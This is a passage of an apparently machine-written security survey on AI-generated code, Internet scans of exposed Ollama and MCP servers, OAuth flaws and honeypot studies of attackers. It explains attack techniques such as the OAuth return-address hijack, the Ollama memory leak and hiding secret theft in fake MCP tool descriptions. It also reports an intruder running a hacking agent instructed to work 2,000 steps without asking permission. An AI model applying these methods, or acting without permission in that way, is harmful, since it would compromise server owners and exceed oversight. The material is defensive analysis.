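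Over the same period, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026), models learned to produce code that compiles almost every time. Compiling is a much lower standard than working, so these figures aren't comparable with those from BaxBench or Wu and colleagues.

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases of each family, and ran 380,800 generated programs through functional and security tests. In every family, the newest release produced working and secure code more often than the oldest. No family closed the gap between how often its code worked and how often it was both working and secure, because newer releases also got better at writing code that merely worked. The newest closed models were also worse than earlier releases at avoiding some memory and integer errors.

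The two findings can be reconciled. Veracode reports an average over many models, including small and weak ones, while Santos de Moura and colleagues compare each model family with its earlier versions. Veracode's tasks also cover only four kinds of vulnerability, and very poor results on one of them, cross-site scripting, lower the average. In cross-site scripting, a web page runs code that an outsider has inserted. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a pass rate of 15% for it. The family comparison is the better guide to progress, because it covers 31 kinds of weakness and checks that the code works. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, the leading closed models reached 73% to 75% on the same set of short tasks, far above their scores on whole applications.

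The early warnings that AI assistants write insecure code therefore still apply, but to a lesser degree. Current models can write secure code much more often than GitHub Copilot could in 2021, but they still often write insecure code when nobody asks for security.

### Surrounding code and reminders

Pearce and colleagues' most useful result may be that the surrounding code affects how often completions are vulnerable. They took one database task, in which 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection, and changed small details of the unfinished program. When they added a secure database function above the part to be completed, none of 18 completions were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when they added an insecure one. A language model continues the text it receives, so it tends to match the quality of the code around it.

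Agents still write less secure code when the surrounding code is insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found this for every agent it tested when it compared secure and insecure surrounding code in large C and C++ projects. The results of Wu and colleagues point the same way. Their agents completed at least as many tasks securely when they rebuilt a larger part of a project as when they filled in one function. The team suggests that the code around a gap may lead the agent to write the old vulnerable version again. Some agents also seemed to reproduce the original vulnerable code from memory. A company with a lot of insecure old code will therefore probably get worse results than one starting afresh.

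The effect of security reminders has changed more. In 2021, adding "in a secure manner" to the comment in the database task didn't help. With the phrase, 10 of 25 completions were vulnerable, compared with 6 without it. In 2026, Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of their agents and added one sentence asking for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
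|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

The sentence added 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four agents, with almost no loss of function, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved. The three agents can evidently write more secure code than they do by default, and a user can get some of that benefit by asking. However, most of the code was still insecure or broken.

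### Logins, keys and permissions

Only some of the weaknesses in these experiments resemble the settings that give strangers access to an AI tool. Pearce and colleagues left out incorrect default permissions because they considered these a matter of installation and system design rather than code, but they tested three related mistakes.

GitHub Copilot did fairly well on two of them. It omitted or mishandled a required login check in 16 of 55 completions and set unsafe file permissions in 12 of 50, and its first suggestion was safe in all of these scenarios. It did worse with passwords and keys. When the unfinished program needed a database connection, 11 of 21 completions contained login details written directly into the code. In another scenario, 11 of 22 did, but only 1 of 22 did after the researchers added lines that loaded the database password from outside the program. This drop is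 another example of the context effect, and developers can easily add such lines themselves.

In 2023, Majdinasab and colleagues found no hard-coded credentials in 47 completions. They had to check for this weakness differently from the original team, so some of the improvement may not be real. Login checks got worse, with 21 of 44 completions vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable completions came from one scenario, a page for a user's account settings.

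The more recent tests suggest that access control is still a weak point. In the main runs by Wu and colleagues, agents produced working and secure code in 34.3% of tasks involving memory safety, but in only 18.3% of those involving access control. For information exposure, where the program must withhold certain data, the figure was 0.7%, and the reminder barely helped. The researchers' explanation is that a good programmer routinely checks memory limits, whereas the rules on who may see what depend on how people will use the software. Neither the code nor the instructions contained those rules.

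Fixed scripts, rather than these agents, built each project and started its services, so the results don't measure how often an agent would leave a database open to the Internet or skip the login on a server. But those settings also depend on who is supposed to have access. An agent asked only to put an application online has to guess who that is, and the results on access control give little reason to expect it to guess correctly.

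## Internet scans for exposed model servers and tool servers

When a person or a coding agent puts an AI tool online with the wrong access rules, outsiders can often detect the mistake because the server responds to their requests. Researchers can therefore count such servers without asking the owners. They have mostly looked for MCP servers and for model servers, which run a language model and return its output to other programs.

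### How a scan works

Most scans start with a search engine for Internet-connected machines, such as Shodan or FOFA. The search engine continually contacts Internet addresses, tries many ports on each (the numbered channels through which a machine's programs accept connections) and stores the replies in an index. Researchers search this index for a fingerprint, a detail that identifies the software, such as its web page title or usual port.

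To confirm a scan result, researchers send the host a harmless request that only the right software would answer properly. Zhou and colleagues started with 28,715 candidate MCP servers, sent each the message that normally opens an MCP connection, and got a valid reply from 7,973. Two researchers then reviewed 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check for model servers. Because any software can use an open port, they also test whether the reply matches a particular program and whether that program reports an installed model. They applied the check to 281.9 million devices on IPv6, the newer and much larger system of Internet addresses, and confirmed a single server running the local-model program Ollama. Most of the devices were routers and similar equipment, which rarely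 run models, so exposed model servers may still be common elsewhere on IPv6. IPv6 has far too many addresses to scan completely, unlike the older system, IPv4.

Scans of IPv4 miss servers too. Censys, which scans every port, reported in *Ollama Drama* that more than a quarter of exposed Ollama servers were not on the default port. Its report on tool servers, *MCP Servers on the Internet*, found that 38.5% of MCP services answered only requests that gave the right hostname, so a scan that tries only IP addresses would not find them. Counts can also be too high. One address offered 177 different MCP services, and Censys suspects it was an intermediary in front of a large group of servers.

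A careful scan is good evidence that a stranger can reach a server and that the server answers some requests without a login, but poor evidence of what the data is worth, whether the owner meant to publish it, or whether anyone has misused it. Censys found a server named "prod-corp-mcp-server" that listed settings for a production database and what looked like many secret keys, but it was most likely a honeypot or a made-up test. From outside, it looked at least as alarming as the open server where Zhou and colleagues found real customer records, including phone numbers and physical addresses.

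Some servers are probably public on purpose. Censys counted 262 copies of a news extractor and 69 weather servers, and leaving a weather server without a login may not be a mistake.

### Model servers

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for 15 programs that people use to run language models or build on them. On 20 April 2025, FOFA's index contained 320,102 matching services. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of these, and Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama, for another 37,242.

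The total includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks. Jupyter is a general programming tool, and many of the notebooks' owners may not use language models at all. The total also includes 28,445 copies of a chat program called Jan, which the researchers identified partly by looking for "Jan" in the page title. They refined their searches and checked a subset of the results by hand, but such a short search term probably still matched some unrelated pages.

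Many of these publicly reachable services still require a login. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, the journal version of the study (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), reports how samples of each program responded to requests sent without one. The requests covered 158 documented endpoints, which are the addresses of individual functions such as listing or deleting models. Ollama servers responded to more than 35% of the requests, while Open WebUI responded to fewer than 0.1%. Since people often install the two together, the gap suggests that the product matters more than how careful the owner is, as Green and Smith argued about older software. These percentages are shares of requests, so they don't show what share of servers are open.

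More than 40% of the services also used unencrypted connections, so anyone on the network path could read the prompts and answers, even where the server required a login.

In *Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that a response alone is weak evidence that an endpoint is exploitable, because a server can report success and still send back an error message. They counted an endpoint as exploitable only if the reply had valid content, with a few exceptions for functions that normally return nothing. Removing dead and duplicate entries before testing left 71,249 servers across 16 platforms. Of those that responded, 75% let anyone use at least some functions without a login.

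The platforms had very different weaknesses. The team reports that 97% of the Ollama servers were open to injection attacks, which let a stranger, for example, replace a model with a copy that has misleading instructions built in. Of the servers running AnythingLLM, a program that answers questions from the owner's documents, 20.2% allowed access without a login. The main problem with Dify, a platform for building AI applications, was default passwords, which left 60.6% of its servers open to abuse. A scan that checked only for missing logins would have missed many of these servers.

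### Why counts of Ollama servers differ so much

The largest published count is 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project between Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, recorded them over 293 days.

That total includes every host that appeared at least once, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times and produced nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations. The observations averaged about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each active host roughly once a day, the number online at any one time was closer to 25,000 than to 175,000. A home computer whose Internet address changes may also have been counted several times.

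| Ollama servers | Counted by | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,600 | Censys | Servers identified with high confidence in a single count |
| About 24,700 | SentinelLABS | Average number of observations per day |
| 155,423 | Hou and colleagues | Matches in FOFA's index on 20 April 2025 |
| 175,108 | SentinelLABS | All hosts seen at least once in 293 days |

The figure from Hou and colleagues is harder to explain, because it is a count for one date yet is more than six times SentinelLABS's daily average. The most likely reason is that a search engine's index keeps entries for servers that have since gone offline. The team counted matches in the index and contacted only a sample of them. Liu and colleagues checked for live servers and found less than half as many across all 16 platforms combined, although their list of platforms was different.

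An exposed server may be of little use to an intruder even if it is online. Censys sent two short questions to each of the 10,600 servers in its scan, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Liu and colleagues cite a smaller test by Cisco in which 214 of more than 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, roughly a fifth, were running a model that responded. The others may have had no model installed or may have been too slow to respond.

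The cumulative total is the better estimate of how many owners have ever made this mistake, although it counts some of them twice. An attacker looking for free computing power today has perhaps 25,000 servers to try, and fewer that are worth using. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 highly capable hosts that were online 87% of the time on average.

SentinelLABS also reports that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, and describes them as able to execute code and reach other systems. It rates tool calling without a login as the most severe risk in its data. The percentage is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the listing describes what the installed model can do, and Ollama does not run tools itself. It returns the model's tool call to the program that sent the prompt, which may or may not run it. A stranger who finds such a server therefore gets a model that can generate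 tool calls, but not necessarily access to any tools. Some owners will have connected theirs to files or databases, but the scan doesn't show how many.

Getting these servers closed is likely to be difficult because campaigns to notify operators, which have reduced the number of misconfigured systems in the past, depend on finding someone to notify. Consumer and other fixed-line telecom networks had the largest share of hosts, at 56%, and up to 19% of hosts could not be matched to a type of network.

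### Whether Ollama is open by default

Hou and colleagues write that Ollama is publicly accessible by default and has no login. SentinelLABS writes that Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine by default, and that changing one setting exposes it. The accounts conflict over the default network address, not the login, and they could both be right if that address differs between a normal installation and a container.

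SentinelLABS is right that Ollama, in a normal installation, listens only on the machine's internal address, which other computers can't reach. Hou and colleagues are right that it has no login, so anyone who can reach the server can list its models, use them or delete them. The default installation is therefore safe only because of its address setting, which many people have a reason to change, for example to use a desktop computer's model from a laptop.

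Ollama behaves differently when installed in a container, a package that runs a program in its own isolated environment. People often use containers to install software on rented servers. Ollama's official container listens on all addresses because otherwise nothing outside the container could reach it. Docker, the usual software for running containers, then makes the chosen port available on all of the machine's network addresses unless the operator restricts it to specific ones. This may do no harm behind a home router, but on a cloud server with a public address and no firewall, an operator who follows the ordinary steps can unintentionally expose Ollama to the internet.

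"Open by default" is nearly accurate for a container on a public machine but wrong for a normal installation. It is hard to tell from outside which setup an exposed server uses.

### Workflow tools and personal assistants

The most recent broad count, from Censys's 2026 report on the state of the Internet, found that 267,915 servers exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025 (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*). An earlier Censys preview of the report, covering 43 tools, gave higher totals of over 294,000 addresses, up from about 183,000. The growth rate is nearly the same in both, so the trend is more reliable than either total.

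The largest group was n8n, with 113,926 servers, or about 43% of the total. n8n is a platform that connects services such as Slack, Google Drive and databases so that they can exchange data automatically. It began as ordinary automation software and added AI later, and the count can't show how many owners use it with a language model. Without n8n, the count of "AI infrastructure" servers would be a little over 150,000.

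An n8n server is a valuable target because it stores the passwords and keys for everything it connects to. Hinton reports that Censys could read the software version on 89% of the exposed servers, and that 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. These figures are based only on version numbers. Some of the flaws need particular settings to work, and Censys says that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable.

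The next largest group was OpenClaw, a personal assistant that acts on a user's email, calendar and other accounts. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of visible installations rose from around 1,000 to 21,639 in under a week at the end of January 2026. OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote access, so thousands of people had apparently undone a safe default within days of installing it. Most of the installations still required a token, a kind of password, before a visitor could do anything, so the total does not show how many were open to anyone.

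CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports that Censys counted 63,070 live OpenClaw installations on 31 March, after a sharp fall from a peak in February. In July, n8n had more than twice as many installations as OpenClaw, which puts OpenClaw's count below 57,000. OpenClaw barely existed in October 2025, so it could account for up to about half of the growth in Censys's total.

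Some of the fastest growth was in tools that store API keys for other services. Censys reports that the number of exposed copies of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests on to many model providers, nearly doubled over the nine months. An attacker who breaks into one copy can take the keys for every provider it uses.

### What exposed MCP servers offer

Counts of MCP servers vary for much the same reasons as counts of Ollama servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* found 1,862 in an early search. Censys found 12,520 services on 28 April 2026, four days after it began looking, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Much of that increase must come from the scanner finding existing servers rather than from new ones. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched certificate records, software directories and public code as well as the usual search engines, and confirmed only 640 during July. He counted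 only servers that gave a full and valid reply, which excluded those that refused the opening message.

Censys requested each server's list of tools and classified the services by tool name, without running any of the tools. It found 1,056 services that offered direct access to databases and 687 that offered control of the machine, such as running commands or managing processes. About 90 servers had tools whose names clearly indicated that they would run any command a caller sent. Another 145 services could handle email or other notifications, and nine appeared to process payments. One server, apparently on a personal laptop, offered a command line and access to the clipboard.

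A list of tool names doesn't show whether the tools work or what they are connected to. However, GuidePoint Security found open servers that led to real business systems. Several gave access to Jira and Confluence, where companies keep their project plans and internal documents, and others to Salesforce and SAP. The owners included organisations in finance, healthcare and law. These findings show that serious cases exist, but not how common they are.

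Padilla went further than most researchers and tested 414 servers by sending them crafted requests. He reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. In one case, a document search tool was open to SQL injection, and a test request returned far more data than a normal search. The maintainer released a patch.

Some of his evidence is less direct. Padilla gave another tool, which fetched web pages, an internal address where cloud machines get their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, and he concluded that the tool could reach the address. A failed connection can also cause a long delay, so this finding is weaker. He acknowledges that he worked alone, and nobody else has repeated the checks by hand.

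Padilla also reports 687 tools that could run commands without a login. Censys's much larger collection from April has exactly the same number of system-control services. It is therefore hard to know what Padilla's figure counts, and the Censys figure is safer to use.

Of the 464 servers he confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) gave no valid reply on 24 July. His most quoted result may be that these servers disappeared within three days, but the 41.6% is better read as the share that didn't answer a second time. Some were probably short-lived experiments. Others may have come back an hour later, since the paper mentions laptops losing their connection and hosting services restarting. The number of confirmed servers also jumped from 140 to 464 between two earlier scans, while the list of candidates grew by only 13%, so the scans themselves seem to have varied. Of the 41 servers he rated most dangerous,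 only nine (22%) didn't answer.

### Missing logins and missing OAuth

Padilla's figure of 91.8% is easy to misread. It is the share of the 414 tested servers that had no OAuth, and a server without OAuth can still ask for a password-like key. Zhou and colleagues separate the possibilities:

| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
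| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

On these figures, 69.55% of servers have no OAuth, but only 40.55% have no login. Padilla's paper has a similar gap. In the only scan for which he reports the number, 106 of 464 servers (about 23%) let callers use tools without any credentials. Later in the paper, he wrongly calls 91.8% the rate of "unauthenticated servers".

His selection of servers pushes the 91.8% up further. He did not test servers that answered the opening message with a demand for a login, and he says he tested only servers that required no authentication to reach. This excluded most servers that require a login, so few servers in the sample would have good authentication. The 40.55% is the better estimate of the share of MCP servers without a login, because it comes from a much larger group that includes protected servers.

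Fixed keys work well enough for one person using one server, but they are less suitable when many people share a server, because they don't establish who is calling. Padilla also found that some servers accepted predictable or even empty keys. In practice, those servers belong with the open ones, regardless of their category in the table.

Goldberg checked 119 servers by hand, and all of them listed their tools to anyone who asked. Some servers may do this but still require a login to run a tool, so a study that counts open lists will report more exposure than one that counts usable tools.

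### Login rules in the MCP standard

The rules on logins changed several times while people were already putting servers online. Zhou and colleagues trace the first four versions:

- November 2024: the standard had no login requirement for remote servers. Its designers mainly had local programs in mind, which the operating system already protects.
- March 2025: OAuth became the framework for logins over the web. The standard also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets an AI application sign itself up with a server automatically.
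- June 2025: servers had to tell applications where to log in, and had to check that each access token was meant for them and not for some other service.
- November 2025: the standard began to prefer another way of identifying applications, and kept dynamic registration mainly for older software.

The July 2026 version then left more of the security work to developers and platform operators.

The MCP specification lets developers run a server with no authorization, so a server that opens its tools to the whole Internet can still comply fully with the standard. If a server does offer authorization over the web, the OAuth rules apply, and some of them are compulsory. This is why Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025, while Padilla describes it as optional. Cruz also refers to "optional authorization" in *It's 2 AM. Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*,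 and Censys found that the protocol doesn't enforce any.

In other products, this would be called an insecure default. The standard permits it, and each developer has to correct it. Padilla recommends the opposite default, where a server on the network uses OAuth unless someone deliberately turns it off.

It's unclear how quickly servers have adopted the newer rules. In Censys's April 2026 count, 89.4% of services reported the March 2025 version, and fewer than 2% reported either later version. But an MCP client and server agree on a version when they connect, so these figures may partly reflect the version that Censys's scanner requested.

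### How automatic registration goes wrong

A server that uses OAuth can still give the wrong person access. In an ordinary OAuth login, an application sends the user's browser to a service's login page. After the user approves, the service sends a one-time code to the application's return address. The application exchanges the code for an access token, which lets it act on the user's account.

The return address is critical because whoever receives the code can usually get the token. Traditionally, a developer registers the application and its return address in advance, and the service sends codes only to that address. This doesn't suit MCP very well, since any of a large number of AI applications may need to connect to any server. Dynamic client registration solves the problem by letting an application submit its own details and receive an identifier immediately.

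Suppose an engineer uses an MCP server that gives her coding assistant access to her company's error reports. An attacker registers a new application with that server and enters his own website as the return address, which the server accepts without checking. He then sends her a link to the login page that contains his application's identifier. The page is genuine, so checking the web address won't reveal the attack. When she logs in and clicks "approve", the server sends an authorization code to the attacker's website, which lets him read the error reports as if he were her. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in a real server of this kind.

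Of the 119 servers tested, 114 accepted any return address from anyone. On 72, the approval page didn't show where the code would go, so even a careful user couldn't notice that it was going to the wrong place. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

Of the 119 servers, 81 also allowed logins that omitted a protection called PKCE or used a weak form of it. With PKCE, the application creates a secret for each login, sends a scrambled version of it at the start, and reveals the secret itself when it collects the token, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. PKCE would not protect the engineer in the example, because the attacker started that login and so knows the secret. To prevent that attack, the server has to restrict the return addresses.

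Many MCP servers also log in to another service on the user's behalf, which adds a second OAuth login. On seven servers, the link for the second login contained the return address for the first, and an attacker could change that address.

The standard's preferred method since November 2025 makes impersonation harder. An application identifies itself with a web address where its developer publishes its details, including the permitted return addresses. An attacker can still publish details for his own application, but can't easily use the name of one the user already trusts.

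All 119 servers tested had at least one flaw, and there were 325 flaws in total. These figures do not represent MCP servers with OAuth in general. The researchers started with the 1,118 of 2,428 OAuth servers that offered dynamic registration, then removed duplicates and any they could not test. The removed servers included 316 with strict company access controls, which are probably better protected than the rest. The 119 servers are about 5% of those with OAuth, and they lean towards servers that let anyone sign up.

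Ordinary OAuth providers have flaws too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 such providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The MCP servers look worse, though the two groups were selected differently. The clearest difference is in registration, where a feature meant to help unknown applications connect also gave strangers a way in.

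## What attackers do with exposed AI servers

A scan can show that strangers could use a server, but not whether any have tried. To find out, researchers set up honeypots that imitate an open AI service. These decoys have no real users, so anyone who contacts one is either exploring or attacking.

It is often hard to tell whether a request to a decoy server comes from an attacker. Search engines such as Shodan, academics, and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, also contact decoys. A researcher checking whether a server is vulnerable may send almost the same request as an attacker.

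Most decoys also have no language model behind them, because a real one would cost money to run and attackers could misuse it. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that answers every request with a prepared reply and cannot connect to other machines. This is safe, but a visitor who asks a question with a checkable answer may notice the deception and leave. If so, the decoy never records how that visitor would have used a working model.

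### The Ollure study

Ollure is a decoy that imitates Ollama. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports on four copies that ran for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two were on a university network. In each place, one copy gave fixed replies, while the other remembered what a visitor had done and could repeat words and solve simple sums. The researchers added delays so that replies took about as long as a real model's. They didn't advertise the decoys, and none required a login.

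The decoys logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. In 79% of the interactions, the visitor only asked which models the server had or which software version it ran.

Another 19% (56,063) asked a model for output. More than half of these were arithmetic questions, such as 7 times 8. Others told the model to say hi, repeat a number or reverse a string of letters. The researchers think the visitors were checking that the server worked and trying to identify the model. Only 19 prompts asked for harmful text, such as instructions for making methamphetamine. This is surprisingly few, since 501 download requests were for "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse such prompts.

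The remaining 3,983 interactions, or 1.4%, were attempts to change the models on the server. Nearly all were downloads from just 45 addresses. Of these downloads, 2,232 used model names that looked like tests, such as "nonexistent". These visitors probably wanted to check whether the server would accept their commands.

A small number of requests were plainly hostile. In 55 cases, the visitor gave a file path instead of a model name, trying to reach cloud credentials, remote login keys or the machine's password file. Some visitors put scripts into the definition of a new model to run commands or install the cryptocurrency miner XMRig. In another 27 requests, visitors tried to plant a message claiming that hackers had broken in and asking for a bitcoin donation. One visitor on a Russian network tried to exploit a series of supposed Ollama flaws, but some of the CVE numbers in its requests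 did not exist or were unrelated to Ollama.

A few machines produced much of the traffic. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, so the percentages partly reflect the behavior of the busiest machines.

### Evidence from other decoys

The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. According to GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of these, or 88%, in eleven days. Their requests named models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, apparently to find misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to paid services. The most common prompt was "hi". GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had a history of exploiting known flaws.

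In a separate campaign, visitors tried to exploit a flaw by making the decoys contact an outside address. GreyNoise thinks they were probably researchers or bug bounty hunters, because both commonly confirm flaws this way. If so, the visitors who sent exploits were less dangerous than those who only asked questions, which makes the content of a request a poor guide to intent.

HIVE-AI (Yáñez and Tobón, 2026), a smaller study, imitated five AI services at one site for 20 days and received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses, according to Elzer and colleagues. Its main purpose was to test a system for analysing attacks, and it did not map the attacks in detail.

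All three studies found that an AI server with no legitimate users still attracts a lot of traffic. HIVE-AI received about 830 requests a day, and the Ollure decoys averaged about 870 each, with individual averages ranging from about 240 to 1,860. Ollure and GreyNoise also found that most of the traffic comes from visitors checking which models a server offers. HIVE-AI has no similar breakdown, but InferD's results support this finding. Of the 24,192 requests InferD received in eight weeks, 64% were for the list of models or the server's front page.

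InferD also recorded a clear attempt to steal secrets. Three addresses sent 601 requests to its imitation of LiteLLM, which forwards requests to many model providers. Each request contained a program that would have searched the machine for about 80 named secrets, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud. The program would have returned them in an ordinary reply, inside the description of a fake MCP tool, so a company that only watches for unusual outgoing connections would miss the theft. A second version that could search more cloud services appeared three days later, so somebody was still developing the program.

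Other decoys have recorded what intruders do after breaking in. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the security company Wiz, describes intruders who installed mining software and took LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory. One hid a mining program in a folder named after the settings folder of Claude Code, a coding assistant, where an administrator might overlook it.

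Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an intruder who used a decoy to run Strix, an AI agent that looks for security holes, against a French online shop. The agent's instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Another group had used up its paid credits with a model provider and was using an exposed server as a backup for its team of agents. Elzer and colleagues did not see anyone use Ollure to attack a third party, but Ollure had no model capable of running such an agent. Wiz and Zenity both sell security products, and neither reports what share of visitors went this far. Their reports are good evidence that these attacks happen, but not of how common they are.

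### Stolen model access for sale

Model providers usually charge by the amount of text a customer sends and receives, so access is worth stealing. Security researchers call this theft LLMjacking. A thief needs either a server that accepts requests from anyone or a key that someone has leaked, for example in published code. To sell the access, the thief sets up a reverse proxy, a server that forwards buyers' requests using the stolen key and returns the answers. The buyers never see the key, and the provider bills the key's owner.

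In May 2024, the security company Sysdig reported evidence of such a proxy after intruders used stolen cloud credentials to reach Anthropic's Claude models. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* later described more than a dozen proxies running on stolen credentials for OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft services. When Sysdig analysed prompts sent through stolen access in 2024, about 95% involved role-play. Many people using stolen access therefore seem to want entertainment. The decoys would hardly reveal this, because nobody can hold a long conversation with one.

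There is little evidence of what victims have paid. Sysdig described one victim who owed $30,000 after three hours, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert. The better-known figures of $46,000 and $100,000 a day are estimates of how much an intruder could spend if nobody noticed. All these figures date from 2024, when models and their prices were different.

An attacker who takes over an open Ollama server usually uses up the owner's computing time and electricity, because most of the models have no usage fees. But Ollama can also forward requests to cloud models, and heavy use of these can be expensive for the owner. About 9,600 of the requests for output that Ollure received named a cloud model.

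*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, gives the most detailed account of resale. It describes a supply chain with three parts. Automated scanners find exposed AI servers. A second group of machines tests whether the servers work, lists their models and checks the quality of their answers. A marketplace called silver.inc then sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, advertising on Discord and Telegram and accepting cryptocurrency and PayPal. On average, the tests came two to eight hours after public scanning activity, so a server exposed for only an afternoon may still be tested.

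Pillar's decoy recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. In their longer report, Cohen and Fogel attribute these sessions to several groups, not just this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that was looking for MCP servers, and they found no confirmed link between that campaign and this operation.

The Internet address that Pillar connects with silver.inc's testing is also one of the two behind the large campaign GreyNoise reported, where it produced 30,514 sessions. This supports the view that the campaign had a commercial purpose. It also means GreyNoise and Pillar observed some of the same attackers, so their counts are not fully independent evidence of how many attackers there are.

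The evidence that silver.inc resold access to exposed servers is fairly strong but indirect. The testing address and the marketplace share a block of Internet addresses, and the timing is consistent with resale. A paying customer's request reaching a decoy would be stronger evidence.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a market in which unofficial resellers sell cheap access to AI models. Their customers include researchers who can't afford the normal price or are in countries where providers restrict access. Providers' terms prohibit reselling keys, but the keys are not necessarily stolen, since a reseller may have paid for them.

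Buyers may also not get the model they pay for. Ollure received 172 prompts instructing its model to pretend to be one of two more capable models, Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. Elzer and colleagues treat this as role-playing, but a reseller passing off a free model as a better one would need much the same instruction.

### The 2026 Ollama memory leak

A software flaw can let an intruder take data from an exposed server as well as computing time. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, that could reveal private data from the server's memory.

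Every model file includes a figure for how much data it contains. Older versions of Ollama did not check this figure when converting a model to a more compact form. If the figure was too high, Ollama read past the end of the data and copied whatever came next in memory into the new model. This could include keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama also lets callers send models to other servers, so an attacker could send out the new model with the private data in it.

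The corrected version checks the stated size against the real amount of data before it starts the conversion. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), Ollama released it as version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, but the release notes did not describe it as a security fix. Owners had little reason to install it quickly until Cyera published its warning on 5 May, almost ten weeks later.

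SentinelLABS and *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, report that a default Ollama installation accepts only local connections, although Cyera writes that it listens on all network addresses. Once the owner opens it to the Internet, anyone can try the attack, because the functions involved don't require a login. Cyera's estimate of 300,000 exposed servers looks high as a measure of immediate risk, because only about 25,000 seem to be online at any one time.

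The patch stops this leak, but strangers can still use an exposed server, delete its models or exploit the next flaw. Restricting access protects against all three, so NewMaxx recommends doing that first and then updating. Cyera also advises owners of servers that were open to the Internet to replace any keys that could have been in memory, since the patch can't recover leaked data.

Nobody had confirmed a real attack using the flaw by 10 May, but attacks could easily go unnoticed because the leak causes no crash or error message. Ollure, which started after the disclosure, logged only 24 attempts to send a model elsewhere, a step an attacker would need to collect the leaked data. The low count is weak evidence against widespread exploitation, because an attacker whose earlier steps failed on a decoy would never have tried to send the model.

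### How much of the traffic is an attack

The share of traffic with clear intent to exploit depends heavily on the definition. Ollure's published categories allow three versions:

| What counts as clear intent | Interactions | Share of all 290,887 |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt to change the server's models | 3,983 | 1.4% |
| The same, without downloads that look like tests | 1,751 | 0.6% |
| Only attempts to create a model, send one elsewhere, or download from a file path or web address | 227 | Under 0.1% |

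Even the strictest version includes some harmless tests, but none of the three versions includes attacks made through prompts. Elzer and colleagues count 4,148 prompts asking about the model or the system behind it, ranging from "what model are you" to requests for passwords. Counting all of these as attacks would add 1.4 percentage points.

InferD's figure is a little higher. The 601 attempts to steal keys made up 2.5% of its traffic and came from only 3 of its 2,342 visiting addresses. In GreyNoise's data, the share is at most 12%, because the campaign that only identified models made up the other 88%, and some of that 12% probably came from researchers. Clear attempts at exploitation probably make up a few percent of recorded requests at most, and possibly well under 1%. Headlines that count every session as an attack greatly overstate the total.

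For the owner of an exposed server, the number of attempts matters more than the share, because a single attempt may be enough to compromise a server with no login and an unpatched flaw. The 227 interactions in the strictest category averaged about two every three days for each Ollure decoy, although they came in bursts.

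## Audits of AI agents that employees build without code

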